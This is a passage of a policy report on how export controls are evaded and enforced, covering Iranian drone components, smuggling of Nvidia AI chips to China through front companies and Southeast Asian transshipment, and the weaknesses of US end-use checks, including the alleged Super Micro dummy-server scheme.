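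BIS activated the ban in April 2018. It covered even common off-the-shelf components, and ZTE soon stopped its main operations, as Fox Business' *China's ZTE will pay $1B fine in deal with US* reported. In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and replace its board and senior managers. It also had to accept an in-house team of compliance coordinators, chosen by BIS and reporting to it, for ten years, according to AJOT's *ZTE Board, Management Changes and Strictest BIS Compliance Requirements Ever*. BIS lifted the ban in July, and in August the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) named Roscoe Howard as the coordinator.

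The ban gave the US government a lot of leverage because ZTE could not operate without American suppliers. A small trading company in Dubai has much less to lose, since its owners can close it and open another. The monitor was also a response to the fact that a company under investigation normally supplies the evidence of its own good behaviour, which is why MKS's auditors had failed.

### American chips in Iranian drones

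Iran's Shahed attack drones contain mostly ordinary electronics. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that examines captured weapons, found parts from more than 70 companies in 13 countries in the Shaheds it studied in 2022. American companies made 82 per cent of the parts. By 2024 their share had fallen to 57 per cent, according to StateWatch's *Iranian Shaheds* (2025).

Some of the drop reflects Russian purchasing rather than export controls, because the later figure includes drones that Russia built itself from the Iranian design. Former US officials and others told reporters that Iran has also replaced some foreign parts with its own over time, according to ChinaTechNews' *Iran's Use of Shahed Drones Reveals Complex Sourcing Tactics With Chinese Involvement* (2026).

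Newly made American parts still get past export controls. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reported in November that a Geran-4, one of the Russian drones in this family, had come down near Kyiv with US chips dated March 2026. The chips had reached the battlefield within eight months of being made. The same article puts US fines over exports to Russia since January 2025 at a total of $5.6 million across six firms. By comparison, ZTE paid $892 million under its first settlement alone.

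The chips are usually first sold lawfully to an international distributor or trader, according to United24 Media's *Western Components Helped Iranian Shahed Drones Reach Cyprus, Dubai, and Beyond*. The markings on a recovered chip can identify the maker and the date, but investigators need sales records to work out who resold it.

In October 2025 BIS added 26 companies and three addresses to the Entity List for allegedly supplying Iran. Of the 29 entries, 19 were in China, nine in Turkey and one in the United Arab Emirates (CM Trade Law, *BIS Adds 26 Entities Mostly in China to the Entity List*, 2025). BIS said that some of the parts had been found in drones that Israeli forces recovered after the Hamas attacks of October 2023 (Kharon, 2025). It described one listed company, Goodview Global, as part of a network supplying drone components to Iran's Revolutionary Guard (International Trade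 Insights). These remain allegations, because a listing is an administrative decision.

Cheap chips are harder to control than pressure transducers. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) points out that American parts are widely available, work with electronics from other countries and come with extensive published engineering advice. Iranian designers can therefore avoid custom components. Order size is also a weaker sign of diversion for chips. According to Albright and colleagues, by 2008 or 2009 European companies and governments treated any inquiry for more than 50 pressure transducers as suspicious. A similar threshold would be useless for mass-market chips, because ordinary electronics factories buy them in bulk.

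### How quickly do networks replace a listed company?

The case of Dutch aviation supplier ASI is one of the few with dates. US customs stopped one of its shipments in January 2007. Prosecutors alleged that the business continued under a new name, Delta Logistics, until at least October, when the US government blocked its exports. The new company was therefore operating within nine months, and perhaps much sooner. ASI's director and his son pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2009.

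Mayrow is weaker evidence, because the related companies that BIS added three months later may have existed all along. But the Washington Post reported in 2009, in a passage that OpenSanctions quotes, that exposed Iranian front companies often reopened elsewhere under different names, and it gave Mayrow as an example.

A convincing front company can be cheap to run. US prosecutors accuse the Irish firm Mac Aviation of buying aircraft parts for Iran, which its owners deny. The Sunday Times found that a father and son ran the firm from their home in rural Ireland and made up employees. A visitor from Rolls-Royce had expected a global business with hundreds of staff.

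BIS now lists addresses as well as names, so a new company triggers a warning if it moves into a listed office. The list had 19 address entries after the October 2025 additions, 18 of them in China, according to Mondaq's *BIS Adds 26 Entities Mostly in China to the Entity List*. Listing addresses makes it slightly harder to replace a listed company with a new one, though a company that exists mainly on paper can rent another office.

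Iranian buyers are too numerous to list easily. The Reuters investigation *Iran's hidden web of military agencies is slipping hardware* (Finch, Michael and colleagues, 2026) identified more than 5,000 agencies that share the defence ministry's address in Tehran. These agencies work through frontmen and foreign shell companies. Reuters found that the network had imported at least $2 billion in military hardware, explosives and trucks since January 2025, despite sanctions and a US naval blockade. Listing the agencies would add little, because sellers already need permission to export most controlled goods to Iran. The foreign shell companies matter more, but Iran can replace them more easily than any other part of the network.

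Hu was much harder for Iran to replace than a company, which takes little effort to register. He was a sales manager with access to customers' licences and friends in the purchasing and accounts departments. His arrest ended Cheng's supply from MKS Shanghai, and Cheng never got another order for transducers.

### Did the controls raise prices and slow the programmes?

Iranian buyers have paid more than legitimate customers for some controlled parts. Cheng's first transducers cost Iran slightly under $1,800 each, while legitimate customers paid about $1,000 to $1,200. Iran paid him more than $1.8 million in all, or roughly $1,500 apiece, so the premium evidently shrank on later orders. Prosecutors allege that Mac Aviation quoted an Iranian aircraft manufacturer twice what Mac Aviation had paid for some fighter-jet parts.

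Evidence of delay is more mixed. Cheng needed about two years to deliver his 1,185 transducers, in batches small enough to avoid attention, and he complained that sanctions were making exports and payments harder. But Iran went from 58 cascades in early 2012 to 89 a year later, even though Hu was arrested in between. At 20 transducers per cascade, the expansion would have required another 620, so Iran either had enough in stock or had found another seller.

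Carbon fibre is probably a better example of a bottleneck. Iran needs a high-strength grade for advanced centrifuges and, as of 2020, had not learned to make it. The raw material keeps for five years at most, so Iran cannot simply stockpile large amounts. US prosecutors describe a network that tried to buy many tonnes of carbon fibre between 2007 and 2013. Officials seized one shipment on its way through Britain, though others appear to have reached Iran.

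For drones, higher prices matter far less. A Shahed costs about $30,000, according to Militarnyi's *US Components Found in Shahed Drones Within Months of Production*. If imported chips accounted for $500 of that (an illustrative figure), doubling their price would raise the drone's cost by less than 2 per cent. Shortages have not kept production down either. Russia launched 120 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in December 2022 and more than 5,000 in December 2025, according to NAKO's *Western technology found in Iran's Shahed drones*.

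## How do restricted AI chips reach China?

Smugglers order AI chips for a permitted destination and then send them on to China, much like Asher Karni, who used this method in Cape Town to get goods to a barred destination. Some chips certainly get through. The Straits Times' *Lawyers suing Nvidia seize ‘gold mine’ in Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang, who heads Nvidia, admitted this to the Senate in December 2026. The number of chips is far less clear, because much of the evidence comes from schemes that investigators happened to catch.

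The cases mostly involve Nvidia's data-centre chips, a type of graphics processing unit (GPU). From oldest to newest, the models are the A100, the H100, the H200 and the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Server makers typically mount eight chips on a baseboard, which forms the core of an AI server.

### The buyer

In the Tampa case, the defendants allegedly first looked for Chinese buyers who wanted Nvidia chips and then placed orders through Janford Realtor, a front company in Florida, according to Fortune's (2025) summary of the indictment. Two of the four defendants owned Janford, which never took part in a real-estate transaction despite its name, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Another defendant, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied chips through his electronics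 company in Alabama.

Buying through an American company helps a smuggler. A sale between two firms inside the United States is not normally an export, so the seller doesn't need a licence. Whoever later ships the chips abroad must obtain one, and the seller may never see a foreign address.

A US attorney said that Hao Global, the company in the Houston case, had "virtually no assets or resources" (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). It could still place large orders because its customers paid in advance. Court documents cited by The Wire China show that another company wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hao Global's owner, Alan Hsu, paid the same sum to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. The two sides agreed to split the order into three transactions.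 Lenovo is not among the defendants.

Payments can reveal a smuggling scheme. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million that originated in China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors in Los Angeles say that ALX Solutions, a California company, was paid by companies in Hong Kong and China, not by the foreign firms to which it supposedly exported chips. The payments included $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024, The Washington Times (2025) reported. A bank could have seen this mismatch, but a chip maker paid by ALX could not.

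### The papers and the labels

ALX bought more than 200 H100s from the server maker Super Micro between August 2023 and July 2024. It declared that the end users were in Singapore and Japan, according to Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld. One 2023 invoice for about $28.5 million listed a customer in Singapore. US export-control officers there could not confirm that the shipment had arrived and found no such company at the address given, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun.

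Prosecutors in a Los Angeles case explained that neither Singapore nor Malaysia required a licence at the time, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). An exporter that named either country as the destination could therefore ship without BIS permission, and no licensing officer looked at the buyer. Cheng's suppliers at MKS had a harder task because they had to name a false customer on a real licence.

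In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. Smugglers can respond by naming a destination the requirement doesn't cover, lying on a licence application or finding a buyer that falls under the exception. Naming another destination is the easiest, though a sudden rise in orders from a country with few data centres would look odd.

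The Houston defendants allegedly also lied about what was in the boxes. According to the complaint against Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, his associates obtained chips through straw purchasers, who bought on their behalf and claimed that the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. People working for Gong at several US warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones bearing the name "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

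A smuggler who disguises chips well enough as generic computer parts can skip the third country, because such parts generally need no licence even for China. The complaint alleges completed and attempted shipments to mainland China and Hong Kong. The risk is that anyone who opens a box can see what is inside. Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled chips and agreed to have them keep quiet about China. After US authorities detained some of the equipment, he allegedly discussed what story would get it released.

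### Onward shipment

The Tampa defendants allegedly sent chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Investigators tracked ALX-linked shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. In a second Los Angeles case, much larger than the ALX one, Greg Lui's company Earthmade Computer allegedly sent servers to China through Kuala Lumpur. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. In the other US cases, the public allegations contain much more about the smugglers than about the chips' final users.

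Shipments are hard to trace once they reach a freight forwarder in a busy port. The forwarder handles goods for many clients, so a delivery of servers to its warehouse looks normal, and the exporter's paperwork doesn't show where they go next. US officials in the country can ask where the servers went, but the forwarder's client may be gone by then.

### What the courts have established

| Case | Goods | Status |
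|---|---|---|
| Houston (Hao Global) | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or nearly exported between October 2024 and May 2025 | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty, and the judge postponed their trial in June 2026 without a new date |
| Tampa (Janford Realtor) | 400 A100s exported; authorities stopped 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s | Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 |
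| Los Angeles (ALX Solutions) | More than 200 H100s, plus gaming cards that also needed a licence | Prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang in August 2025 |
| Los Angeles (Earthmade Computer) | More than $300 million of servers | Prosecutors charged Lui in October 2026 |

Hsu's guilty plea is the strongest evidence here. It establishes that he and others knowingly exported or tried to export the chips and falsified the shipping papers, but the account of the SANDKYAN labels comes from the separate complaint against Gong. The Los Angeles case described in the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* is also based on a complaint, which requires less evidence than a conviction.

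EconoTimes reports guilty pleas, judgments and one decision excluding key evidence in five US prosecutions, but does not say which case that decision came from. Such a ruling can badly damage a prosecution, but it is a weaker sign of whether the chips went to China, because judges often exclude evidence over how investigators obtained it.

Hours after the Justice Department announced the charges in the Houston case in December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to vetted customers in China. Lawyers for one defendant argued that the White House's deliberations might help prove their client innocent, and Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over internal records, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). He withdrew the order on 15 June 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand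 for White House Records* (2026) reported.

Prosecutors have a good legal response to the policy change, which is that nobody had licensed these sales when the defendants allegedly made them. But the change may still make it harder to persuade a jury that the chips were dangerous in Chinese hands.

### Taiwan's indictment

On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people, including an Nvidia worker, over exports of Super Micro servers to China, according to CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026). The indictment covers 130 servers with B300 chips, and prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China. At eight chips per server, those 74 would contain 592 chips.

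The number is small, but the B300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so smugglers are moving newer chips as well as old stock. *Before We Close the NVIDIA Case, Did Anyone Open It?* (Wu, 2026) also cites a Bloomberg report of Blackwell chips at a data centre in Shanghai. If prosecutors prove their case against the Nvidia worker, it would resemble the inside job at MKS.

### Why Singapore charges fraud

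In July 2026, Singapore's prosecutors added fraud and money-laundering charges against four people and brought new charges against four companies over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips (Hsiao, 2026, *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*). One of the four people, Alan Wei of Aperia Group, pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say that he and the others misrepresented themselves to obtain the servers and then rerouted them to China (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*).

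The alleged victim is therefore the supplier. Singapore courts do not enforce the EAR, but lying to a company to obtain goods can be a crime there, whatever the goods are. The false end-user statement, which in US law is a step towards an illegal export, is itself the offence in Singapore. This probably explains why prosecutors could bring charges while saying only that the servers "may" have held controlled chips. They have to prove what the buyer told the seller, and the servers' contents and destination matter mainly as evidence that it was false.

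A host country can bring a fraud charge without copying the American control list, so this approach avoids the gap that Malaysian police found in the Scope case. It works less well if someone at the supplier knew where the goods were going, because the supplier is then hard to present as a victim. US prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Super Micro knowingly took part in a separate scheme, which he denies.

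A later case in Singapore may be much bigger. In November 2026 prosecutors charged a Chinese executive over questionable purchases of 917 servers, which may also contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight, the total would be about 7,300 chips, more than twelve times the number in the Taiwanese indictment. So far the allegations concern how the servers were bought, although the article's headline calls them smuggled.

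### What trade records show

Court cases reveal only the smugglers whom investigators caught. For *Covert Compute*, a C4ADS study, Kondi (2026) instead searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for restricted Nvidia chips.

The trade data contained 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, so a typical shipment may have been little more than one eight-chip server. In the Chinese records, universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought them from companies without the relevant credentials, as part of contracts worth millions of dollars. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

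These figures are almost certainly well below the true totals, as Kondi acknowledges. The search of government records covered only about six months, and she counted a chip only if a document named it. A box with a SANDKYAN label and papers for generic computer parts would not have appeared in her trade data. Public institutions must publish their purchases, but private AI companies, which probably want far more chips than universities do, normally don't.

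Individual entries could still be wrong. A contract may name a chip that the seller never delivered, and customs records can misdescribe goods in either direction. Kondi says the chips "likely" reached their Chinese users.

### How much computing power gets through?

A widely cited 2025 estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Any such estimate has to assume how much smuggling goes undetected, and modest changes in that assumption can change the total substantially.

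The later US prosecutions allow a rough comparison. Dennis adds up four cases, including the Super Micro one but not ALX, and gets about $974 million. The Houston order works out at about $23,000 per chip ($55.6 million for 2,400 chips). Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\$974\text{ million}}{\$23{,}000} \approx 42{,}000\text{ chips}$$

The estimate of 42,000 chips is probably too high for what those four schemes delivered. Much of the $974 million paid for complete servers, which contain other expensive parts, and newer chips cost more than $23,000. The Houston figure also includes chips that never left the country, and most of the rest is alleged. Even 42,000 chips over several years is far fewer than the CNAS median of 140,000 for 2024 alone, which would have cost about $3.2 billion at the same price per chip.

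The two figures can both be about right if prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade. The government presents its record as strong, citing 17 defendants in six investigations (*Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice*, 2026). But insiders told CBS News that the commerce secretary and his deputies had obstructed such cases, and one source said that some had "died inside Commerce" (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, 2026). If so, the number of prosecutions partly reflects decisions in Washington and is a poor guide to the amount of smuggling.

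The computing power of a given number of chips also depends on the model. An A100 performs about 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, while an H100's TPP is about 15,800. The 400 A100s in the Tampa case therefore have about as much computing power as 126 H100s. When both the number of chips and the mix of models are uncertain, the range of an estimate is even wider in computing power than in chips.

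### What do smuggled chips cost?

Black-market prices could help show how well the controls work. If smuggling is difficult and risky, Chinese buyers should pay far more than the normal price. A small premium would suggest that the chips are fairly easy to get or that buyers have acceptable alternatives.

The 56 chips in Kondi's study cost about $30,400 each, roughly 31 per cent more than those in the Houston order. The comparison is weak because the purchases happened at different times, probably included different models and came bundled with other goods. Invoices from smuggling cases are even less reliable. ALX's $28.5 million invoice is about six times what 200 H100s would have cost at the Houston price, so it either covered other goods or overstated the sale.

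For what it is worth, a premium of about a third is similar to what Iran paid for Cheng's transducers over the whole period. It would also leave smugglers able to compete with legal sales. Under Trump's plan, the US government would take 25 per cent of the revenue from H200s sold to China. To earn $23,000 after paying that share, Nvidia would have to charge

$$\frac{\$23{,}000}{1 - 0.25} \approx \$30{,}700$$

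which is close to the price in Kondi's data. A Chinese buyer might still prefer a legal chip because it comes with a warranty and support, but it wouldn't save much money.

### How do these networks compare with Pakistan's and Iran's?

Chip smuggling uses many of the same methods as nuclear smuggling. Khan's agents bought through South Africa and Dubai, and the chip smugglers allegedly used Malaysia and Singapore, because sellers would have been less willing or less able to ship directly. Cheng removed serial numbers from transducers, and Gong's workers allegedly removed Nvidia's labels. In both trades, suppliers generally relied on the buyer to identify the end user, although the buyer had the most reason to lie.

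Most suppliers in the Business World case probably made too few sales to notice a pattern, but restricted AI chips come overwhelmingly from Nvidia and go through a limited number of server makers. Super Micro's servers or chips appear in the ALX case, in Taiwan's indictment and in a US indictment of its co-founder. Each of these companies can compare orders across many customers, and a government that wants to change how sellers behave has only a few to persuade.

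AI chips are also more expensive than pocket-sized transducers and harder to hide once installed, because a large cluster fills a building with heavy racks that need a great deal of power and cooling. They are easier to hide in transit. The Tampa defendants allegedly tried to ship 50 H200s separately from any server, and a shipping container can hold many such chips.

Scale may be the most important difference. Iran paid Cheng $1.8 million for enough transducers to equip all its cascades. At the Houston price, that would buy only 78 chips, and a large AI data centre uses tens of thousands. A Chinese AI developer would need many schemes the size of the one in Tampa, or a few as large as Lui's allegedly was. Chip controls can limit how much computing power China gets even if many small shipments get through, as long as they stop the large orders.

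## How well do end-use checks detect diversion?

BIS uses end-use checks to compare a buyer's statement with what is at the buyer's address. Diverters depend on nobody making this comparison. BIS can visit before it grants a licence (a pre-licence check) or after delivery (a post-shipment verification).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-licence checks. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in the 2025 calendar year, so it visited the buyer before deciding in fewer than one case in 500. Until November 2026, most chip sales to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence, so BIS could not do pre-licence checks on them.

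### How a check works

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) explains that export compliance specialists search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments and submit their choices for approval. Export control officers based at US embassies and consulates then make most of the visits to carry out the checks, about 88 per cent in fiscal 2025. In countries that no officer covers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send special agents from the United States.

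Before the visit, the specialist tries to get the licence, invoice, shipping documents and a description of the product from the exporter. The officer uses these to confirm that the buyer has the goods and is using them as the licence allows. Afterwards the officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating, but a supervisor makes the final decision.

An American officer has no power to enter a warehouse in another country, so the host state has to allow the visit. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and arranges a date through the embassy. Some hosts also take part in the check. Singaporean law enforcement officials joined BIS agents for a June 2025 check at the company Megaspeed, according to the Commerce and Justice Departments. But asking for consent usually means giving notice, so a dishonest buyer has time to prepare.

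The rating determines what BIS should do next. The inspector general's audit covered 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, most of them aimed at goods that might reach those countries through somewhere else:

| Rating | Meaning | Number | Required follow-up | What BIS did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer has the goods and is following the rules | 544 (80%) | None | – |
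| Unfavourable | Signs of diversion or another violation | 38 (6%) | Internal watch list and an investigative lead | Opened no lead in 7 cases |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | 94 (14%) | Internal watch list, and sometimes nomination to the Unverified List | Left 15 off the watch list; put 8 on the Unverified List |

The watch list flags companies for extra scrutiny if they appear in a later licence application. Once a company is on the Unverified List, which is public, exporters can no longer use licence exceptions to supply it, and they need a signed statement from it before sending controlled items that don't require a licence. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* points out that a failed check hurts the foreign customer and also limits what the exporter can ship.

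Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a host government blocks an end-use check for 60 days, BIS starts adding the company to the Unverified List. If the government is still blocking the check 60 days after the listing, BIS starts moving the company to the Entity List.

This threat may have worked in China, which had often delayed checks. BIS approved 62 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2022 and 238 the following year, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). But China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that winter, so the new policy probably explains only part of the increase.

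### What do the results say about diversion?

BIS told the inspector general that almost 20 per cent of the Russia-related checks had unfavourable results, and that this demonstrated the checks' effectiveness. Officers found signs of a violation in only 6 per cent of cases. In another 14 per cent, they could not complete the check, sometimes because they could not find the company. Learning that a company cannot be found is useful, but it doesn't establish where the goods went.

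These percentages also don't measure how common diversion is, because specialists try to pick suspicious shipments to check. A higher failure rate could mean more smuggling or better targeting. Blue Lantern, the State Department's separate programme for checking arms exports, rated just under a third of its cases unfavourable in fiscal 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That is about five times the rate for dual-use goods, but the difference may reflect how cases are chosen rather than how honest the buyers are.

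A favourable rating is also hard to interpret because both honest buyers and buyers who deceived the inspector can receive one. BIS normally learns of the deception only if other evidence turns up. The inspector general found that BIS had no real way to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

### Weaknesses in the programme

BIS's targeting was much less systematic than its written process. The audit of Russia-related checks found that specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. Most of the eight specialists interviewed either did not know about BIS's targeting guide or did not use it. None of the eight carried out a risk assessment, and they reviewed different periods, with one looking at the past 12 months of transactions and another going back as far as five years.

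The auditors examined 157 checks in detail and found that 111 lacked supporting documents in BIS's case system. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of these but could find none for seven, not even the trip report. BIS also took up to 706 days to add a company to its internal watch list after an unverified check, although officials said this should take days. In one case, a company supposedly based in Hong Kong did not respond to BIS and had no premises there. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

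BIS approved 642 end-use checks in China and Hong Kong over five years, or roughly one for every 14,600 of the about 9.3 million exports the United States sent there. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that 99 of these checks were still open in the system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and managers learned of the problem only through the audit. In 13 of the other 76 checks, the results were bad but specialists had failed to put the companies on the watch list.

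BIS accepted the China audit's recommendations but rejected its conclusion that enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. In its reply to the Russia audit, it also reasonably objected to comparisons with total exports, since most exports fall outside its authority and goods such as soybeans don't need national-security inspections. The delays and missing records are harder to defend, because they concern checks that BIS had decided were worth making.

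### Officers and money

In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations abroad. It opened 2,988 checks in those two years. If the officers handled 88 per cent of them, as they did in 2025, each made about 120 visits a year, or more than two a week. These visits were often in several countries and covered goods as different as firearms and semiconductors.

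BIS's funding has grown faster than the number of end-use checks. *Export Controls* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that this funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, an increase of 52 per cent after inflation. More than half of the 182 new positions went to an office that protects communications supply chains inside the United States. Between 2013 and 2023 the annual number of checks rose by 46 per cent, from 1,033 to 1,509, while additions to the Entity List rose by 151 per cent.

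GAO's main criticism was that BIS did not know how many people it needed. BIS had last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016, and its statistics included the number of checks but not how long each took. BIS told GAO it had used a staffing model to work out its needs, but did not share the model.

For fiscal 2026, the administration requested $239.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security's defence-related work, which includes end-use checks (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025). This was about twice the $117.4 million enacted for 2024. Congress has since provided money specifically to hire more export control officers.

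In some regions, BIS has relied on staff with other jobs to carry out end-use checks. A GAO study of firearms exports found that trade-promotion officials might introduce an American business to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor. A bad result could end sales they had helped arrange, and BIS had no guidance on keeping the two duties apart.

### The Super Micro case

Better targeting and more officers would help only if inspectors can recognise diversion when they arrive. Prosecutors in New York describe a scheme designed to hide diversion from inspectors.

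In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, the California server maker: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom they call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant, according to Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive has said that the three deceived the company.

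According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the scheme worked as follows:

1. Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers that brokers had already promised to customers in China.
2. Company-1 falsely claimed to be the end user.
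3. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1.
4. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

Company-1 allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

Super Micro's compliance staff grew suspicious as the orders increased. They put shipments on hold and began audits, but Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. These details come from *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment.

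The company recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, EconoTimes reported. Prosecutors say that the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working "dummy" servers. One of the auditors was allegedly elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense, while Sun supplied photos and videos of the dummies (KEYT also reported this allegation).

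Even a genuine count of 2,107 servers would probably have left many unaccounted for. Dividing $2.5 billion by 2,107 gives about $1.2 million per server, whereas eight chips at the price in the Houston case would cost $184,000. Complete servers cost more than their chips, and newer chips cost more than old ones, but probably not enough to explain the difference. The auditors may have checked only some of Company-1's purchases. Either way, a count is useful only if someone compares it with the number of servers the buyer should have.

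In December 2025 the Commerce Department came to inspect. Sun and another broker allegedly set up a warehouse with some of the dummies from August. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them, then packed the dummies into Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded this on 18 December, the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

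Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's 2026 article of the same title. He must give evidence if prosecutors ask, and the court will sentence him in September 2027.

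Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he still denied the charges when Sun changed his plea. Liaw is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large. Sun's plea establishes his own guilt on the four counts, but it doesn't prove the prosecutors' allegations against Liaw or Chang.

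It is also unclear whether the dummies fooled the government. Prosecutors describe the December preparations as an attempt to pass the inspection. They filed the indictment three months later, so investigators may already have suspected Company-1 when they visited. There is stronger evidence that the August audit failed, because it produced a specific number that was allegedly worthless.

### Why spot checks miss substitutes

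Inspectors rarely have time to examine everything, but a small random sample can be surprisingly effective. Suppose that a buyer has diverted 10 per cent of its servers. An inspector picks 22 at random from the sales records and asks to see each one. The chance that all 22 are present is 0.9 multiplied by itself 22 times, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

$$1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.90$$

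or about 90 per cent. The size of the warehouse makes little difference. A sample of 22 works almost as well for 20,000 servers as for 2,000, provided that the inspector chooses them and the buyer can't predict the choice.

Now suppose that the buyer fills 95 per cent of the gaps with convincing dummies. Only one diverted server in 20 leaves a visible gap, so the inspector can notice a problem with just 0.5 per cent of the stock. The same sample now gives

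$$1 - 0.995^{22} \approx 0.10$$

The chance of detection has fallen from 90 per cent to about 10 per cent. The inspector would need to look at about 460 servers to get back to 90 per cent. If dummies fill every gap, looking at more servers doesn't help, because the inspector could count the entire warehouse and find nothing missing, as allegedly happened in August 2025.

### Switching the servers on

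To detect dummy servers, an inspector can choose servers at random and have someone switch them on and run a short calculation that needs the advanced chips. The inspector can also use software to read the serial numbers stored in the chips, which don't change when someone removes a server's label with a hair dryer, and compare them with the maker's records.

In the example, this brings the chance of detection with a sample of 22 servers back to about 90 per cent, because a dummy now counts as a gap. A warehouse like Company-1's would need far fewer tests. If nine out of ten servers were dummies, testing two at random would find at least one dummy 99 per cent of the time.

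Running the servers takes more work than reading their labels, because an eight-chip AI server can draw about 10 kilowatts and a storage warehouse may not have suitable power or cooling. But a buyer who keeps very expensive servers in boxes for months should have to explain why, since they lose value as newer chips come out. If the buyer says the servers are in use, the inspector can ask for electricity bills. At 10 kilowatts each, 2,107 servers would need about 21 megawatts, before cooling. Electricity use confirmed by the power company is much harder to fake than a lease.

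A buyer could still borrow real servers for the day, or move the same ones between sites ahead of the inspectors. Checking several sites at once or verifying each chip's location electronically would make this harder. Inspectors also can't tell who has been using a server over a network just by seeing that it works.

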